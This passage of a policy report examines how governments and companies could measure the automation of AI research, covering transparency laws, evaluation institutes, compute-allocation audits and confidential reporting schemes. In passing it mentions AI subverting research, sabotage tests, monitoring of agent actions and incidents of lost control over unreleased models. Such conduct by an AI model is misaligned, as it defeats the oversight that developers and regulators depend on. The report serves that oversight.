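Securities filings are an unreliable basis for tracking AI progress. A company largely decides which technical figures investors need, and it can drop a figure the next year. Google and Meta, unlike Anthropic, have many businesses besides AI, and the research spending they report covers all of them. A company that never sells shares to the public doesn't have to file.

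### The laws compared with the indicators

In July 2025, CSET brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits to discuss automated AI research. Toner and colleagues concluded in their January 2026 report that the early transparency laws, mainly the EU's Code of Practice and SB 53, "do not focus on indicators of progress in AI R&D automation". Since then, New York has finalised its law and Illinois has passed one. The next table compares all of these rules, and securities law, with the fourteen indicators from Chan and colleagues.

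| Indicator | Nearest existing duty | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | State reports on new models; EU model evaluations | Companies include them only if they treat research automation as a serious risk |
| Tests of whether safeguards catch sabotage; tests of models' tendency to misbehave | The same, and state frameworks on internal use | No standard test, so results are hard to compare |
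| Incidents of AI subverting research | State and EU incident reports | Minor incidents and near misses |
| Compute efficiency | EU records of training compute | Regular reporting and publication |
| Compute allocation | EU records of training compute | Experiments, internal inference and customer use |
| Capital share; researchers' numbers and performance | Securities filings | A separate figure for AI research; companies that aren't listed |
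| Permission lists; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | State frameworks, which describe internal governance | What AI is actually allowed to do or decide |
| Staff surveys; researchers' use of time; trials of people, AI and mixed teams; defects in AI-generated work | None | Everything |

The finding holds up, and the newer state laws have hardly changed it because they copied so much of California's. The table shows no duty to report any indicator itself, regularly and in a standard form. Existing duties come closest to covering the indicators of what models can do and how they misbehave, and are furthest from covering those of how much of the work AI has taken over.

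The laws also leave out measures on CSET's list. Toner and colleagues consider the size and difficulty of the tasks that companies delegate to AI especially valuable to track, but no law requires companies to report them. They also think it would be fairly easy to collect data on the gap between a company's best internal model and its best released one. The state laws require companies to publish a model's release date but not the date when staff began using it, so readers can't calculate the gap. METR had to get dates of first internal use from Anthropic.

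### Whether incident and framework reports are enough

Supporters of the present approach can argue that governments should focus on harm. Fast research doesn't injure anyone by itself, and the framework laws already require companies to explain which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do about them. California's legislature found that prompt incident reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. A company can update its framework when its research changes, whereas a list of indicators in a statute may soon become outdated. If a legislature had required companies to report lines of code per engineer in 2025, it would now be collecting numbers that Anthropic says overstate productivity.

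Mandatory reporting could even reduce what officials learn. Some participants in CSET's workshop who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally. A strict legal duty might lead companies to run every answer past their lawyers and volunteer nothing else.

But incident reports can't show how much time is left to prepare. Suppose AI leads 5% of the research at one company and 60% at another, and neither has had a serious incident. Neither files a report, although the second may be about to advance much faster. An incident would reveal the difference too late for the warning to be of much use. California's legislature also gave tracking "the frontier of artificial intelligence research" as a reason for acting, and reports of rare accidents don't track that frontier.

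Frameworks do cover future AI progress, but each company chooses its own threshold and how to measure it. Outsiders may not learn how close the company is to that threshold, as happened with Anthropic's August risk report. Informal briefings don't solve this, because the public can't see them and officials can't easily compare what different companies choose to mention.

The worry about outdated indicators is a good reason not to write particular measures into a statute, but legislators can leave the list to an agency that can update it. New York has partly done this by allowing its new office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency (Public.Law (2026), *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*). The office could use that power to ask about AI's role in research, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants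 the federal government to do (DiMolfetta (2026), *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

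## How governments could support tracking

Governments can also track AI without waiting for companies to report. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should set up permanent teams to do this, because AI was changing too fast for traditional regulation to keep up. At the time, governments often learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard.

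Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which is gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement to see what changes. As an example of measurement, in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that performance differed considerably between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like this continuously. They also wanted governments to follow research papers, benchmark scores, data sets and compute, partly because changes in the inputs to AI can sometimes give earlier warning than test results.

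Governments could pay others to do all of this, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted them to keep the core of it in-house. The results would then be more likely to fit the decisions officials have to make. Governments would also gain staff who understand the technology and can advise other departments, and they could reuse the same tools when new questions came up. The main danger Whittlestone and Clark saw was that a measurement body would produce information nobody in government used. This happened with the FAA's data before the Potomac collision. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects that a particular department had asked for.

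They also predicted that if governments did nothing, officials would know less and less compared with companies, be surprised by new systems and respond with hurried laws. Companies would fund measurement that suited their own interests. Some of this has come true. Much of the evidence on automated research comes from the companies themselves, including Anthropic, which Clark co-founded. But METR and Epoch AI also took on some of the measurement that governments weren't doing, and a company would be unlikely to pay for findings like METR's on Anthropic's public risk report.

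Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal would give governments too little access to track research automation. Apart from some confidential sharing on security matters, they did not want governments to see more of a company's information than an ordinary customer could. That was more reasonable when companies published how they built their models, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020. Today, a government team with a customer's access could run benchmarks and count the cooling fans at data centers, but it couldn't find out how much of a company's research is led by AI.

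### The American and British institutes

The American and British governments each set up an institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute. Both mainly test what models can do, especially in areas that matter for national security, such as hacking and biology, and both have published some of their results.

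CAISI depends on companies' cooperation. In May 2026 it signed agreements on national security testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). Such tests can give early warning that a model is able to do certain kinds of research, but they don't show whether its developer has delegated that research to it.

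In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, concluded that the US government lacked the institutions to keep up with signs that AI research was becoming fully automated. Its paper, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year. IFP had earlier suggested the same budget with a staff of 184, or about $457,000 per person if none of it went to computing or outside contracts. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, suggested $50–100 million.

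IFP calls the sum a minimum and considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. It wants CAISI to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet-level official and to be able to place its own staff inside the companies.

### Measuring directly or paying others to do it

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much work direct measurement would take. It took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it twice a year at five companies would take about 280 person-weeks, or roughly six full-time staff. A government could easily pay six people, but it would find it harder to hire people with the right skills, whom the companies also want, and to get the access that Anthropic gave METR voluntarily.

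Governments could also pay for better tests. By Lee's figures, timing four people on a 160-hour task costs $32,000 or more. A hundred such tasks would cost at least $3.2 million, about 4% of the budget IFP proposes. They would relieve the shortage of long tasks that made METR's estimates so uncertain in early 2026. A government could keep the tasks secret so that no model trains on them, and let several evaluators use them under supervision.

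Governments could fund independent trackers. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes someone at METR who described it and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced" compared with the scale and pace of AI development. These organisations were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough and to carry out all the assessments that companies and governments wanted.

An evaluator that relies on one government agency for funding may hesitate to criticise it, and a new administration can end its grant. Multi-year grants with a written right to publish would reduce both problems. Governments also have good reason to fund both their own teams and independent ones, because government staff can see classified material and a non-profit can more easily say in public that the government has missed something.

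METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan that needs no new law. METR would assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into regular public assessments of the industry. It would draw on tests of the most advanced models, evidence of real-world effects, and information requested from the companies. METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks.

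An industry-wide assessment would be more useful to the public than separate reports, and somewhat less embarrassing for each company. But any company can refuse to take part or redact the evidence. Governments could help by supporting assessments only on the condition that the assessor may always tell readers whether its findings depend on redacted material. METR's terms with Anthropic include this condition.

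### Standard definitions

In its September figures, Anthropic reported that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety in one sample week in July, or about 12% counting only the research that AI was driving (吕, 2026, *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*). Both figures are legitimate, but if one company published the first and a rival the second, the rival would seem to care twice as much about safety.

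Anthropic rated its work on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which is a start towards a common standard. It rated AI as at least collaborating with people on more than 90% of the work in August. But according to 吕, Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary between collaborating and leading is partly subjective, and that comparing companies would require common methods and outside checks.

NIST is an obvious choice to write the definitions, because setting standards is its job. It could publish a few dozen descriptions of real research projects, each with an agreed rating and the reasons for it. Companies would rate the same projects without seeing the answers, and any company whose ratings were consistently too high or too low would have to adjust. This would take months of meetings but very little money. Compute categories would be a sensible place to start, because auditors can check them against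 the companies' machine records.

### Confidential reports and legal protection

The most detailed proposal for confidential reporting is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026). It would apply to companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These companies would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research, and would have to report any important change between filings within four business days of discovering it. The timetable is modeled on the one that US securities law sets for listed companies.

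Companies would base these reports on quantities that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute that AI uses to work autonomously in each part of the research. Estimates such as "researcher-equivalent hours" could only supplement them. Companies would also report how much of the AI's autonomous output people examine, and whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge it. According to 吕, for example, Anthropic's AI agents took more than a billion actions in August, and monitoring after the fact flagged about 100,000 conversations a week, of which about 50 reached human reviewers. That may be adequate if the automatic filters are good, but a regulator would need several quarters of such figures, and tests of the filters, to find out.

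The government would publish an annual report combining the companies' answers. Only the part on safety, evaluation and oversight would also require public summaries, because Americans for Responsible Innovation considers it less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. Officials would get a warning every quarter, but the annual total could be badly out of date by the time the public sees it.

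The blueprint offers companies several protections in return. The reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Companies could correct honest mistakes without a penalty, though not knowingly false statements, and nobody could punish them for a truthful report alone. Officials could still use what they learned to order an inspection or to judge whether a company had followed its own safety framework. This protection is much weaker than the Census Bureau's, but it would let the government act on a warning.

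Employees who report misleading disclosures also need legal protection. An employee may know that a company's report understates how much of its research AI is doing, even if no law requires the company to publish the true figure. Toner and colleagues note that most existing whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct. California's SB 53 also covers dangers it defines as catastrophic, and a federal bill from May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover dangers to public safety and national security. Laws like these cost the government little and help it check every other kind of report. Companies that want to share data with one another would still need new antitrust guidance, because US agencies have not yet replaced the old guidance.

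### Where the proposals disagree

| Proposal | What companies would share | Who would see it | Would the law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's workshop report, by Toner and colleagues | Key indicators of research automation | One option: details for the government, general figures for the public | Left open |
| IFP | Measures of capabilities, compute, staff, and the work they give to AI | Mostly the public | Only for risk management, incidents and the rules for models' behaviour |
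| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Checkable measures of automation and human review | The government; the public gets an annual total and summaries on safety | Yes |
| METR | Evidence for an assessment of each company | The assessor; the public gets a report on the whole industry | No |

CSET's participants generally wanted more transparency but disagreed on how much should be compulsory or public. Toner and colleagues therefore set out options, including milder ones such as informal requests and inviting company staff to testify.

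IFP and Americans for Responsible Innovation both want much more information, but they would get it in nearly opposite ways. IFP wants companies to publish most of it voluntarily, except for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies don't have. It argues that competitors probably already know the industry's general technical trends, and that each company's use of AI in research matters enough to the public to outweigh commercial secrecy. It asks employees to press their managers to publish, and industry bodies to set new norms.

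IFP's own evidence casts doubt on voluntary publication, since it found that companies disclosed most of this information in a limited way or not at all. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations told the Senate that voluntary transparency would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". IFP's approach looked more promising in the following months, when Anthropic published its measurements and gave METR access, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released their loss curves. But each company chose its own units and when to publish, and the figures still can't be compared. Voluntary publication seems able to produce interesting numbers quickly, but a consistent series from every company probably requires a law.

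In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed another framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. At the time, DiMolfetta reported, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with AI developers.

Several bills in Congress would require some disclosure, though mostly of risks and incidents:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, and incident reports within 72 hours.
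- The draft Great American AI Act would have companies report critical safety incidents to CAISI's director, who would also license outside verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).
- Another bill would have the Federal Trade Commission, working with NIST and others, set disclosure rules for the largest models (Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*).
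- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to covering automation. IFP explains that it would require a report on an internal model that "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research.

Even that last report would show only that a model had reached a certain ability, not whether AI's share of the research was 20% or 60%, or how quickly that share was rising. METR's *AI action plan comment* had already advised the US government in 2025 to measure automation at the leading developers.

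### From a company's logs to a published total

Compute allocation is probably the best figure to try first. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the figures and ideally with government support. He argues that nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research would require verified reporting, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored computers to exceed the limit.

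Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could produce such figures. Adding the government's part gives a quarterly cycle like this:

1. The company's software records every job on its machines, including the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the user and the purpose. The record is wrong if some machines are missing from it, for example chips rented from another company. An auditor can compare the total with purchase records and electricity use.
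2. The company converts different chips to a common unit. Suppose research gets 40% of the chip-hours, but all on new chips that are 2.5 times as fast as the rest. Research then gets 62.5% of the compute, and a report in plain chip-hours would hide this.
3. It sorts the jobs into categories. This is the easiest place to cheat, because a project that makes models both safer and more capable could go in either. The auditor needs to open a random sample of jobs and classify them independently.
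4. It sends its totals to the agency. The agency checks the units, compares the figures with last quarter's and with outside estimates, and asks about sudden changes. If nobody on the staff understands AI research, the company can explain away almost anything.
5. The agency adds up the companies' figures, tests whether the total would expose any one of them, and publishes it. With only five or six companies, one refusal can make the total both misleading and unsafe to publish.
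6. A named official compares the results with levels agreed in advance and decides whether to act. Without this step, the rest is just record-keeping.

Quarterly reporting would also be slow. If companies file a month after the quarter ends and the agency publishes a month after that, the data will be about three and a half months old on average when they come out. It would be better for companies to report a few totals every month and the full breakdown every quarter.

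Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their system would not be reliable enough to verify an agreed slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to hide research. They believe more intrusive auditing could reduce the error to as little as about 6%, even under that pressure. Nobody has yet tried this at a frontier company. For ordinary tracking, where less depends on each figure, the basic version would be much better than guessing from leaked financial documents.

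### Objections to a government role

Reporting takes time, and companies often have little incentive to spend money collecting information that outsiders want. But the blueprint covers only the largest developers, which need records of their compute anyway. The four-day rule would be more of a burden, because it can be hard to say when a gradual change was "discovered". At Anthropic, for example, the share of research that AI led rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. A fixed trigger, such as a rise of five points since the last report, would prevent many disputes over the date.

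Theft is a more serious worry. A database of every company's resources and research priorities would be a prime target for foreign spies, and exempting it from freedom of information requests would not protect it from hackers. The agency can limit the damage by collecting only totals and having inspectors examine the detailed logs on the company's premises. It could also wait until it has proper security before asking for the most sensitive figures. The remaining risk is a good reason to collect a few indicators well instead of all fourteen at once.

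Officials might also misuse the figures to punish a company whose leaders had criticised the president or to help a favoured rival. Better data could let an official with wide powers and secret rules do more harm. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, in August 2026 the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, the group also objected to the White House's decision to keep its AI framework secret from everyone but the companies.

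The usual safeguards are to write the permitted uses into law, let companies challenge decisions in court, and fix publication dates in advance so that nobody can hold back an embarrassing total. The blueprint applies some of these safeguards to emergency orders, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. One of IFP's five tests for any policy is whether it avoids a regulator that is "likely to be misused."

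It may be too early to fix definitions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather see the evidence published first and standards developed from it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes a similar objection to OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which relies on measures and definitions that don't yet exist.

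This objection is strong against legal limits based on a single number but much weaker against collecting data, because developing good definitions requires trying some. Americans for Responsible Innovation would put only broad categories in the law and let the regulator revise the details. When the regulator changes a definition, it should also publish figures under both the old and new versions. Better data might still not settle the main dispute. Toner and colleagues found that experts who disagreed about automated research also made different assumptions about how such research works, and could interpret the same new evidence differently.

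Compulsory reports could also end the frank conversations that some officials now have with companies. It would help to protect truthful reports and honest corrections, and to keep informal talks separate, with a rule that nothing said in them counts as a filing. But these conversations are easy to overrate. In its letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

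A US law would not cover companies that train their models in China and don't do business in the United States. American totals could then show research slowing down while it sped up elsewhere. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider using their intelligence agencies to learn more about such companies, and IFP proposes that the agencies build a joint team on Chinese technology. The agencies' estimates would mostly remain secret and be far less precise than a company's own records. IFP also proposes talks with China on common guidelines, and cooperation between countries that have national AI institutes. Those institutes could at least agree on definitions, so that if a foreign company or government later chose to report, its figures would be comparable.
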